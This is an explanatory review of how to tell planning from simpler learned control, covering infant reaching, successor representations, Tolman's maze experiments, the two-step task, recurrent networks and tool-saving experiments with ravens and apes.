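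In a stricter test, experimenters change how much an infant wants an outcome and check whether its choice of action changes too, much like moving the food in the maze. Jacquey and colleagues report that children under two don't reliably pass such tests. But in another task, infants of about seven months will pull a cloth to get a toy resting on it. The gap between predicting and acting therefore depends on the action and on how experimenters test it.

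Reaching appears to be an exception. According to *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, infants start to reach for slowly moving objects at the same age as for stationary ones. They begin before the object is within range and aim at a place where hand and object will meet. The infant may be acting on a prediction of the meeting place, or following a constant-bearing rule, which also produces a path that leads there from early on. We can't tell which from the direction of the reach.

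### A model with two routes and a gate

*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (Lago, 2026) starts from the gap between prediction and control and presents a computer model of infant movement. The model receives a small image containing a red cursor and a white goal. It must move the cursor along a horizontal line to the goal, but it controls the cursor only through a two-joint arm that doesn't appear in the image. It also receives signals from the joints, similar to those that let people feel where their limbs are. The goal moves to a new random position each time, so learning one fixed movement doesn't help.

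Lago varied the difficulty with a single number called task demand. At low demand, the goal is far away and the cursor can stop within five pixels of it. At high demand, the goal is close but the cursor must stop much nearer to it, within 0.6 pixels when demand is 0.88.

In Lago's model, the controller can act reactively, by responding to what the system currently observes, or prospectively, by working from a rollout of about ten steps made with a learned transition function. This use of "prospective" is almost the opposite of the ecological one. In Lago's scheme, a walker following the constant-bearing rule would be acting reactively, because the walker responds to what is in view and simulates nothing.

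A small attention network, called the gate, sets how much weight each route gets. It takes in the last k steps of experience, including prediction error, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The gate is needed because errors build up during a rollout. A simulated cursor that ends up two pixels from the real one is accurate enough when the tolerance is five pixels, but not when it's 0.6. The gate should therefore favour the prospective route when demand is low and the reactive route when demand is high.

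Lago found that it learns to do so only if the context window, k, is long enough. She measured the contrast between the gate's confidence at low and high demand. A contrast of zero means the gate is equally confident at both.

| Context window (steps) | Contrast between low and high demand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.113 |
| 32 | 0.192 |
| 64 or more | about 0.198 |

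Arbitration is practically absent with a window of four steps or fewer, weak at eight steps and clear at 32, after which a longer window adds very little. Lago describes a sharp threshold and explains it by the length of the rollout, since the gate has to cover about ten steps to take in the whole simulated movement. The explanation is plausible, but most of the increase comes between 8 and 32 steps, which looks more gradual than sharp. Adding layers to the gate made less difference, with contrasts of 0.164, 0.192 and 0.195 for one, two and three layers.

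In a separate experiment, the gate learned which object in the image the system controls. Its confidence over time closely followed an exponential moving average, which gives recent steps more weight. Lago then replaced the gate with a fixed average of this kind, but the replacement stayed at 0.50 whatever the task demand, with a contrast of 0.0006. So a formula can describe how the gate's confidence builds up without being able to replace the gate. This isn't very surprising, because the gate receives the task demand as an input and a fixed average can't respond to it.

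Lago says that this kind of short-range predictive control is "not planning in the full sense". It also falls short of Bush and colleagues' three conditions. The system simulates where its movement will lead, but the experiments don't show it rejecting one course of action because another leads to a better outcome. The gate checks whether the predictions are accurate enough to use, not whether the predicted outcome is good.

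### How much of this emerged

Lago presents the work as an account of how reactive and prospective control emerge and compete during learning. But she built both routes, the transition function, and the gate into the system before training. She also gave it a description of how the arm's joints connect and a trained component that divides the image into objects. The system had to learn only what its actions do and when to use each route.

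Even the second of these had substantial help. In the arbitration experiment, training pushed the gate's output towards a preset target for each level of task demand. The actions came from an oracle, meaning that the experimenter, not the learned controller, supplied them. The gate therefore learned an allocation that Lago had specified, rather than discovering by trying both routes that simulation is worthwhile on long, forgiving reaches. The experiment mainly shows how much recent history the gate needs to learn that allocation.

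The results also concern the gate's confidence rather than how often the cursor reached the goal, so they don't show that the prospective route improves performance. And because the model had the connection from prediction to action from the start, it can't explain how infants go from expecting a sound at seven months to using it to choose a movement at twelve months.

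## How can learning one step at a time yield expectations many steps ahead?

The prospective route in Lago's model predicts about ten steps ahead by running a one-step model ten times, and its errors build up with each run. An agent can also learn long-range expectations without running a model forwards. The value agent at the fork did this by moving each estimate towards the next one, so that over many walks the earlier estimates came to reflect the consequences of distant events. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar, because brief bursts of dopamine activity closely resemble the method's error signal.

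The method is temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps a value V(s) for every state s, which is its estimate of the discounted reward from there on. After moving from s to the next state s′, it makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

R(s) is the reward at s, γ is the discount, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the error.

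Suppose a corridor has three states, A, B and C, always visited in that order, with a reward of 10 at C, where the walk ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and the learning rate α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. On the first walk, the agent finds the reward and C's value becomes 10. A and B stay at 0 because the next state's value was still 0 when each was updated. On the second walk, B's value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the third, A's becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The effect of the reward moves back one state per walk, and the agent never simulates the route from A to C. With a smaller learning rate, the estimates approach the same values more slowly.

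Temporal-difference learning has a different objective from next-step prediction, although both learn from one step of experience at a time. At A, a next-step predictor only has to predict B, whereas a value learner has to match a target that includes V(B), which already summarises everything after B. Temporal-difference learning therefore explains how an agent can learn about distant outcomes from single steps, but it uses a target that extends past the next step.

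### Storing where each state leads

A's value of 8.1 combines two facts, that A leads to C and that C is worth 10. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan showed that an agent can learn the first fact separately, in a table called the successor representation. Each row belongs to a starting state, and each column shows how often the agent expects to visit a given state from there, with later visits counting for less:

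M(s, s′) = expected value of the sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the agent is in s′

The present moment counts as step 0, so a state's own entry is at least 1. The agent learns the table by the same kind of update, applied to a whole row at once:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1_s + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

Here 1_s is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. In other words, the places the agent expects to visit from s are s itself plus, slightly discounted, the places it expects to visit from the next state. In the corridor, the table settles at these numbers:

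| Starting from | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To value a state, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row by the reward at that place and adds up the results. A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. Suppose someone then carries the agent to C, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 2. It changes one number in its list of rewards, and A's value immediately becomes 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, an update the value agent at the fork couldn't make.

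The successor representation fails when the corridor itself changes. Suppose B now leads to an empty state, D, and the agent learns this by starting at B several times. Row B correctly becomes 0 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.9 for D, so B's value falls to 0. Row A doesn't change, because the agent updates a state's row only when it leaves that state. Row A still holds 0.81 for C, so A's value stays at 8.1, even though the only way out of A is through B. If the agent could choose between A and another state worth 5, it would go to A.

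A successor table satisfies the middle claim used to describe the four agents at the fork. Row A contains a separate entry for C, two steps away, and changing that entry changes the choice, so the agent looks ahead without any rollout. Russek and colleagues note that the number of entries is the square of the number of states, so a maze with 100 squares needs memory for 10,000 entries. To choose, however, the agent only has to do one round of multiplying and adding.

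### Tolman's rats and two kinds of change

Moving the food in the maze was an example of reward revaluation, a change in what a place is worth. Transition revaluation is a change in which places lead to which others. The best-known example is the detour test, in which experimenters block a familiar route. In both kinds of test, the agent must learn about the change only where it happened, because otherwise it could relearn the route from the start.

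The tests come from maze experiments that Edward Tolman and others began about a century ago. Rats explored a maze of T-junctions without food and showed no obvious improvement. When experimenters put food in the goal box between 3 and 11 days later, these rats did much better than rats that had found food there from their first day in the maze. Tolman concluded that the first group had learned the layout while exploring, and called this latent learning. Psychologists took this as evidence of an internal map, and later researchers as evidence of model-based control.

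Russek and colleagues questioned that step by simulating the tests on a 10×10 grid, with 500 runs for each algorithm. In the latent learning test, an agent explored for 25,000 steps, then learned about a new reward by starting at the reward's location 20 times. An agent with a successor table could then immediately take the shortest path from the original starting point, but an agent with stored values couldn't, even when it predicted one step ahead before choosing.

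In the detour test, the agent explored, walked to a reward five times, and then made 40 attempts to pass a new wall from the square beside it. When returned to the start, the agent with the successor table headed straight for the wall. The researchers varied the parameters widely and found no setting that let an algorithm pass a test it had failed. Latent learning therefore doesn't require a one-step model of the maze, let alone a planner. Taking a detour after meeting the wall only from the square beside it is better evidence than latent learning, but experiments that test this are rare. In many of the animal studies they review, the animals met the barrier after starting from the usual place, which would let even the plain successor table update the rows for the squares along the way. The original detour results were also mixed.

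Some cases of reward revaluation don't need a successor table. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses rats that learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters deprived the rats of salt for the first time, the rats immediately went to the salt lever. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this, because the rats had never found salt rewarding. An animal could do it by learning separate values for salt, sugar and water, then adding them up, weighted by its current needs. A large rise in the weight on salt would change its preference at once. The paper shows that this method uses much less memory than a successor table. However, the method only handles changes in need, so it wouldn't find food that someone had moved.

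### Two repairs, and where planning begins

Russek and colleagues propose two ways to fix the stale row. In the first, the agent also learns a one-step transition model under its usual behaviour, T, and recomputes the table from it before each choice:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The identity matrix I gives each state the 1 for its own visit. Each further term adds the places the agent would reach one step later. In the altered corridor, T contains the links from A to B and from B to D, so row A of the new matrix has 0.81 under D and 0 under C. A's value falls to 0 without another visit to A, and the agent passes the detour test.

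The recomputation assumes that the agent will keep behaving as before. Suppose B has a second exit, to E, that the agent never uses, and someone shows it a reward of 20 at E. The best value from A is now 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. But T gives the move from B to E a probability of almost 0, so the computed value of A stays at about 8.1. The researchers call this test policy revaluation, because the change in reward should change the agent's later actions as well as its first one. In their simulation, the agent had made 20 trips to a reward of 10, from two starting points. When they put a reward of 20 elsewhere and the agent learned about it by starting there, it still went to the smaller reward from its original starting point.

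The other repair is replay, in which the agent stores individual steps and repeats the updates from memory between decisions. Once row B is correct, replaying the remembered step from A to B, with α at 1, corrects row A too. To handle policy revaluation, the researchers stored a row for every action in every state. They based each replayed update on the best next action under the current rewards, regardless of what the agent had done. After 10,000 replayed steps, the agent went to the larger reward.

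| Algorithm | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored values plus one predicted step | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table, updated from experience | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table, recomputed from a one-step model | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor table with plenty of replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Successor table with little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
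| Stored values with plenty of replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stored values with little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Reading from a successor table isn't planning, because it only retrieves expectations stored earlier. Recomputing the table begins to fit the usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning, since the agent now uses a learned model to work out consequences before it acts. But it is hard to say that this meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions, because the agent evaluates its first move by where it leads but takes the rest of the route from habit and never considers changing it. To plan in the full sense, the agent would also have to compare alternatives for later actions before choosing.

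Replay does let later actions compete, but this happens between decisions, as in the overnight rehearsal at the fork. Replay is therefore background planning, which Bush and colleagues exclude.

Designers built both repairs into these agents, so the simulations don't show that either would emerge from learning. But the first may need very little machinery. Russek and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, could carry it out if it had one unit per state and connections proportional to γT. Activating the unit for A would spread activity to B, then to D, and the units' total activity over time would give row A without an added search routine.

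There is reasonable evidence that brains replay experience. During rest and sleep, cells in the rodent hippocampus repeat sequences of activity from earlier behaviour, and two studies found that suppressing the bursts in which this replay happens slowed learning in mazes. These findings fit replay of a successor table and replay of plain values equally well. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) used brain imaging during a revaluation task and linked replay between decisions to later replanning. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues, 2020) notes that replay also occurs while people are working on a task, so finding it doesn't by itself show whether they plan before the decision or during it.

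### What people do when the sequence changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on both kinds of change. Participants first watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw altered versions that started from the second picture. In one condition, the two rewards had swapped places. In the other, the third pictures had swapped places, each keeping its original reward. Finally, participants said which of the two first pictures they would rather start from. Both changes should reverse the preference, although nobody had seen the full altered sequences.

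A learner using only a successor table should adapt fully when the rewards swap and not at all when the pictures swap, which changes the transitions. A perfect model-based learner should adapt equally well to both. The researchers scored the change in preference from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete reversal. The 58 participants averaged 0.52 for rewards and 0.45 for transitions. The researchers explained this with a mixture of a successor table and model-based computation. The model-based part is needed because a successor table alone would produce a transition score of 0. The evidence for the table is the difference of 0.07 between the two scores.

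In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) produced a similar pattern without storing a successor table. Their model keeps a separate memory of each picture it has seen, along with the reward and a context, which is a blend of recent pictures weighted toward the latest. To evaluate a starting picture, the model retrieves a matching memory, adds that memory's reward to a running total, updates the context and retrieves again. This chain of retrievals is a kind of rollout made from individual memories. The model repeats it for each starting picture and compares the totals.

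Across 58 runs, the model scored 0.52 for rewards and 0.34 for transitions. Both scores are below 1 because the model sometimes retrieves an outdated memory. The transition score is lower because the old memories of the third picture include a trace of the first. When the model simulates a sequence from the first picture, that trace biases it towards the old ending. The new memories lack this trace because they began at the second picture.

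The model's gap of 0.18 is more than twice as large as the human one, so the model reproduces the direction of the effect better than its size. The result still weakens the case for a stored successor table, because a person who simulated both sequences and compared them, but sometimes remembered the wrong ending, could show the same difference as someone who relied partly on such a table. Giallanza and colleagues argue that keeping old memories is often useful outside this task, because people and animals quickly readapt when an earlier situation returns.

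A model-based learner that picks up new rewards faster than new transitions could also produce the gap. A policy revaluation test should distinguish the two explanations, because such a learner would pass it and a standard successor table would fail. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) included this test in a study of 520 people. The study compared heavier and lighter drinkers in a virtual bar or apartment. The most useful group here is the 130 lighter drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash.

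Over 24 trials, participants learned which of four paths through ten states was best. They then made nine short trips starting partway through, where they could discover that the reward or the connections had changed. Finally, they had five trials from the beginning without feedback. They usually adapted when the reward had changed, but when the connections had changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. This result is much closer to the failure that a successor table predicts than the earlier experiment's score of 0.45 was. The newer task used a larger environment and changed all the connections between two of its stages, which may have left participants with too much to recombine.

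The same people did as well at policy revaluation as at reward revaluation, which a standard successor table can't explain. The researchers suggest that they may have built a table for random wandering, perhaps from the four opening trials, in which they had to try every path once. Row A would then include some expected visits to E, the unused exit in the corridor example, so a large reward at E would raise A's value. The table would still fail when the connections changed.

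The alternative, a model-based learner that is slow to update its transitions, predicts roughly the same choices. It fitted somewhat worse, averaging 148 against 141 on a measure where lower is better, but each average had a standard error of almost 6. Participants also chose faster after a change in connections (529 milliseconds) than after a change in reward (576), whereas step-by-step simulation should take time in both cases. This favours the table, but the researchers devised that version after their original models had failed, and they don't claim that the evidence is conclusive.

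### How exploration shapes what an animal learns

A successor table depends on the behaviour that produced it. This was a weakness in policy revaluation, but in latent learning it may explain why some kinds of exploration help rats more than others. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, start from an experiment by Karn and Munn. Some rats explored a maze without food until they reached the future goal, when the experimenters ended the trial. Others explored for the same amount of time but left the maze from wherever they happened to be. The first group later learned fastest, followed by the second group and then by rats that had not explored.

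In a similar experiment, rats swam to a hidden platform. Rats that had earlier been placed on a platform in the wrong location were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon became faster than them.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these procedures with neural networks that learn a successor representation, giving each agent 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most. The other two kinds also helped overall, but with images as input, exploration that ended at the wrong place worsened performance in the first few rewarded trials. The researchers examined the networks just before the reward appeared and found that the agents that had stopped at the goal already had expectations that favoured routes towards it.

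One-way doors had a similar effect. When the doors kept the agent moving forwards during unrewarded exploration, it could later master the maze without doors, with trials limited to 500 steps, unlike agents that had explored without doors.

The researchers conclude that these effects depend on the successor representation in particular, because they didn't appear in an agent that learned action values with replay. But that agent can't represent model-based learners in general, because replaying experience without reward teaches it almost nothing about the maze. An agent that built a proper transition model might behave differently. The simulations also replayed extra steps from the goal to itself after trials that ended there, to represent the time rats spend confined in the goal box. The agents that explored continuously didn't have these extra steps, so part of the advantage may come from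 them. The researchers found that their agents needed the extra steps in order to learn at all.

### Detours and latent learning in sequence predictors

A network trained on records of people walking learns something close to T, the one-step model of where they usually go next. If it predicts many steps in a row, each from its own previous predictions, it produces the paths those walkers would typically have taken, including their habit of ignoring the exit to E. A network can avoid this only if its records include people changing course after rewards or routes changed, so that it learns to predict how people adapt.

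*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested how next-token predictors handle detours. It trained transformers of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The networks' route planning broke down when detours were introduced. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeated the task. On ordinary routes, every network's top prediction was a legal turn 100% of the time, so that score couldn't show which networks had learned better maps of the city. Its detour test replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time and checked whether the taxi still reached its destination.

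Unlike Tolman's detour, this test leaves the streets unchanged and requires the network to recover after someone pushes the taxi off its route. A network could pass if it had learned routes to the destination from every corner, even if it couldn't change them when told that a bridge had closed. Failure is also hard to interpret. The researchers reconstructed a street map from each network's outputs and found that it looked little like Manhattan, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) points out that a network with an accurate map could produce the same outputs if it lost track of its location.

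*Latent learning* (2025) applies Tolman's idea to language models more directly. A model may learn from its training text that Plato taught Aristotle, yet have trouble saying who taught Aristotle if training only ever required the fact in the other direction. The answer follows from what the model learned, but training didn't directly push the model to store the fact in a form that would help answer this question. The model can usually work out the answer when the original statement is in its context. The paper therefore proposes adding an episodic memory that retrieves the relevant experience when a new question makes it useful, much as the model of Giallanza and colleagues retrieves old pictures when it has to make a choice.

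## Why is behaviour alone weak evidence of planning?

A successor table and an error-prone simulation can lead to nearly the same choices, as the experiment with swapped pictures showed. In research on planning, someone often finds that an animal, a person or a network chooses as a planner would, and then someone else finds a simpler process that makes the same choices.

### A reward after a rare transition

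Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011, and it became the most popular way to measure how much people use a model when they choose. At the first step, a participant picks option A or option B. Option A leads to room a on 70% of trials and to room b on the other 30%, while option B has the opposite odds. The frequent outcomes are called common transitions, and the others rare transitions. In each room, the participant picks one of two further options and either wins a reward or doesn't. The chances of winning drift between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn.

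The most informative trials are those in which a participant picks A, lands in room b by a rare transition, and wins. Suppose both rooms were worth 0.5 beforehand and the win raises room b to 0.75. A planner combines these values with what it knows about the transitions:

Value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

When an agent picks option A, ends up in room b and wins, a planner should switch to B, because B usually leads to room b. The simplest model-free learner credits the win to the option it picked, which raises its value for A from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it repeats A. If the agent loses in room b instead, the planner picks A again and the model-free learner tries B.

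Researchers usually measure how often people repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. They infer model-free learning if only the outcome affects this rate, and planning if the outcome's effect depends on the transition. Most groups of people show a mixture of the two patterns.

### Passing as a planner without a model

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated several learners on this task and on a simplified version meant for animals. In the simplified version, common transitions occur 80% of the time and each room has a single option. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap every 50 trials. These changes increase the benefit of planning, but they also make other strategies easier to mistake for it.

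Even the simplest model-free learner, which ignores transitions, showed the planner's pattern in the simplified task. When the learner picks the better option, it has usually learned to prefer that option by a wide margin. Picking the better option also makes a win after a common transition and a loss after a rare one more likely. Those results therefore tend to follow choices that the learner already strongly preferred, and it repeats those choices because of that earlier preference. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction other researchers had suggested, which accounts for whether the choice was the better one, removes this false sign of planning.

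The correction doesn't help with their next learner, which treats the last trial as a cue. It learns separate values for A and B for each of four events on the last trial (a win or loss in room a or b) and settles on a fixed rule. It picks A after a win in room a and B after a win in room b. After a loss, it picks the option that usually leads to the other room. The table shows what each learner tends to do after picking A.

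| What happened after picking A | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common transition, win | Repeats A | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition, loss | Switches to B | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats A | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, loss | Switches to B | Repeats A | Repeats A |

The last two columns are identical, although the rule never predicts where an option will lead. Trials before the latest one can still distinguish the rule from a planner, because they affect only the planner's choices.

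A third strategy closes most of that gap. It estimates which room is currently the good one from all recent wins and losses, and picks the option that goes with that room. In the simplified task it earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's even over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the data, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each learner and knew which strategy had produced each set.

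This doesn't overturn most of the research on people. Participants typically do only about 200 trials, and experimenters explain the transitions beforehand, so participants have a reason to use a model and little time to discover a substitute. The worry is greater for animals, which often need long training, and for practised people. After extended practice, a simultaneous demanding task no longer disrupts people's apparently model-based choices. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a rule of this kind.

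### Planning that barely pays

Another problem with the original task is that planning hardly improves the result. When Akam and colleagues tuned each learner to earn as much reward as possible, the model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness.

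They traced this to five features of the task. The options' chances of winning are usually close together, and they change slowly enough for a model-free learner to track them. Rare transitions often send a planner to the room it was trying to avoid. The second choice, which both kinds of learner make in the same way, makes the first choice matter less. A single win or loss is also weak evidence of how good an option is. Changing one feature made little difference, but changing all five made the link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

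Kool and colleagues then tested people on the original task and a redesigned one, and analysed data from 381 participants. The redesigned task starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. Each pair has one ship that always flies to a red planet and one that always flies to a purple planet. A planner that finds a good payoff on the red planet can use this knowledge with either pair, but a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

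In the redesigned task, people whose choices looked more model-based also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original task the correlation was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero at that sample size. People also relied more on a model when doing so earned them more. On a scale where 1 means pure planning, the median weight was 0.48 in the redesigned task and 0.27 in the original.

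So a person who doesn't plan in the original task may be able to plan but have no reason to make the effort. But in the redesigned task, whether people repeat or switch their choice after a single trial no longer clearly separates the strategies, so researchers have to fit complete models to each person's choices. Their conclusion then depends on which models they include, and Akam and colleagues' results show how much a missing model can matter.

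### A network with the planner's pattern

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. Training consisted of many episodes of ten trials each. In each episode, one room, chosen at random, gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. Each option led to its usual room 75% of the time in every episode. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers froze its connections, so it could keep track of the current episode only through its activity.

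The trained network very clearly showed the pattern expected of a planner. After a rare transition, it switched its choice if it had won and repeated it if it had lost. When the researchers withheld the reward input, the network performed no better than chance.

One reading is that the network learned to plan without a built-in planner. Model-free training adjusted its connections, but the resulting process may have used knowledge of the transitions to work out each choice.

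The network may instead have learned a rule fitted to this family of tasks, such as the fixed rule in the table. That rule works very well here because if a room gives a reward, there is a 90% chance that it's the good one, and if it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that the other one is. Since option A goes with room a in every episode, picking A after a win in room a is always a good choice. The network would need at most a running estimate of which room is good.

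Wang and colleagues mention both possibilities and lean towards the second, a model-free system with a suitable representation. They write, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They think more varied training could still produce something closer to planning, and cite earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard method for computing the best route.

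Another of their experiments shows that a learned routine can look far-sighted. The network had five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. Nine paid 1 and one paid 5, and the position of the best lever changed between episodes. The eleventh lever paid at most 1, but the amount showed which lever paid 5. A first pull on that lever returned 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pull on one of the others. The network learned to pull it first and then go straight to the best lever. Giving up immediate reward for more later is prospective control. But the informative lever was in the same place in every episode, so the routine "pull lever eleven, then the one it points to" would be enough to produce this behaviour.

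### Apes and ravens that saved tools

Animal researchers have a standard test of planning called the spoon test. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, an animal that has seen a problem must collect a suitable tool somewhere else and keep it for later use.

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save tools for later. The apes first learned to get food with a tube that fitted into an apparatus and, separately, with a hook that reached a bottle. In the tests, they chose between the right tool and three useless objects while they couldn't get at the food. The apes then had to leave the room, and the experimenters removed any objects left behind. An hour later, or 14 hours later in a second experiment, the apes returned and could use a tool if they had brought one. They saved suitable tools more often than expected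 from a baseline.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports similar tests with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. They could also learn that certain other objects were useless. Later, in a different place, they chose between the stone or token and three useless objects, then had to wait 15 minutes before they could use the item. They chose and used the stone successfully in 79% of trials, and picked the token 143 times out of 144. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token.

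In a harder test, the tray also held a piece of food that the raven could eat at once. The birds still chose the stone or the token about 73% of the time, giving up the food for a better reward 15 minutes later. When they could use the item immediately, they chose it every time.

### A simulation without foresight

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) asked whether a simple learner would do the same. His simulated animals store a value for each action towards an object or situation, and another for the object or situation itself. After each action, the animal moves both values part of the way towards the worth of whatever came next, including any value already attached to the new situation. This is much like temporal-difference learning, but without discounting.

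Psychologists call the result conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before food. In Lind's simulations the food is worth 6, and each update moves a situation's value a fifth of the way towards the value of what follows. If values start at zero, the first successful use of the stone raises the value of being at the box to 1.2. The next time the raven picks up the stone and reaches the box, the stone gains a fifth of that, or 0.24. With enough practice, the stone's value approaches the food's. By the time the raven sees the tray, it can pick the stone for this learned value, without thinking about the box.

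Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of both studies. Picking at random would give 25% correct choices with four objects on offer, and 20% when the tray also held food. The simulated animals did much better than this, and they reproduced several patterns in the real data:

- The ravens outperformed the apes, having had more training and some experience of the useless objects.
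- The apes improved with the tube and did worse when they moved on to the hook.
- The ravens did worse when the tray held food and they had to wait, but were nearly perfect when they could use the item at once.

The simulations matched the animals' behaviour less closely in the details. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and the real ravens' choice of tokens dropped more sharply when there was food on the tray. The largest mismatch was in the last ape experiment, where two new apes got food for bringing back the hook but didn't have to use it. They brought it back in only two of 16 trials, less often than the simulation predicted. Lind also had to guess what the animals knew at the start, including how often the ravens had tried the useless objects.

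Lind also ran a simpler model, in which actions have values but objects don't. It failed completely. Picking up a tool is never immediately followed by food, so the model increasingly took the small piece of food instead. Researchers who test only this simpler kind of learning can easily conclude that an animal must be planning. Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out as a full explanation of these results.

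### How defenders of animal planning reply

Kabadayi and Osvath anticipated some of this. They point out that the ravens chose the working item in all eight first trials across the two tasks, before they could form a habit of choosing it from the tray. This rules out learning during the test, but the birds had already traded tokens for food 35 times before it, so in Lind's model the token was valuable before the first tray appeared.

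They also argue that if the stone were simply valuable in itself, the ravens should choose it equally often whether or not they had to wait. Lind replies that the two experiments also differed in how they rewarded the choice. Without a delay, the food followed every correct choice almost at once, and his model learns more from that. The experiment without a delay also came last, after the birds had had more rewarded practice.

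The dispute is partly about what "planning" means. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently sense, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind says his model meets that definition, even though it can't simulate different outcomes. If he's right, the definition covers prospective control in general, and the ravens could meet it without evaluating any consequences.

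Later experiments with crows address the objection more directly. According to *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, the persistent worry is that animals choose a tool for its present value, and a study of children supported that worry. The children saw a particular problem and then chose from objects that included two valuable ones, so value alone didn't identify the right choice. The crow study concludes that crows can choose a tool for a specific future task. This is better evidence than picking one valuable object out of four, but a bird could still succeed by following a rule if its training had taught it which tool to take after seeing each apparatus.

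In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested crows on problems in which they needed one tool to get another. Each stage was out of sight of the others, so a crow had to keep track of something it couldn't see. That counts in favour of look-ahead, though it's less clear that the crows compared different courses of action.

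Some of the defenders' best evidence concerns food storage, which Lind says his model can't yet handle. Scrub-jays store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast. But *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that Canada jays didn't do this, and that researchers still disagree about what such experiments show. Researchers who study apes are cautious too. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save an object and trade it for food after a long delay, but acknowledges that they may have chosen the object only because training had made it so rewarding.

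### What a stronger test needs

Revaluation and detour tests are stronger because they introduce a change that the agent has never experienced from the place where it must choose. Suppose ravens learn that a stone opens one box and a stick opens another. The birds then discover, with no tools around, that the stone's box is now always empty. Later, somewhere else, they choose between a stone and a stick. In Lind's model, the box loses its value but the stone doesn't, because the stone's value changes only when a bird picks it up and sees what follows. The model would keep choosing the stone as often as before, whereas a planner would take the stick on its first try.

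The agent also mustn't get a chance to relearn. In both tool studies, correct choices kept earning food throughout nearly all the tests, so Lind recommends testing without rewards. A network can adapt even when its connections are frozen, as Wang and colleagues' network did through its activity alone. It may still adapt when the reward is withheld, because the missing reward could act as a loss and make it switch. The first choice after the change is therefore the clearest evidence.

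Finally, the researchers need to test a serious rival model with the same procedure and show that it fails. The test with the empty box would exclude Lind's model but not a successor table, which adapts to changes in reward. To exclude the table too, they could change where an action leads. Akam and colleagues suggest a similar change to the two-step task, occasionally reversing which option usually leads to which room. The simple rule then fails because a win in room a no longer always favours A.

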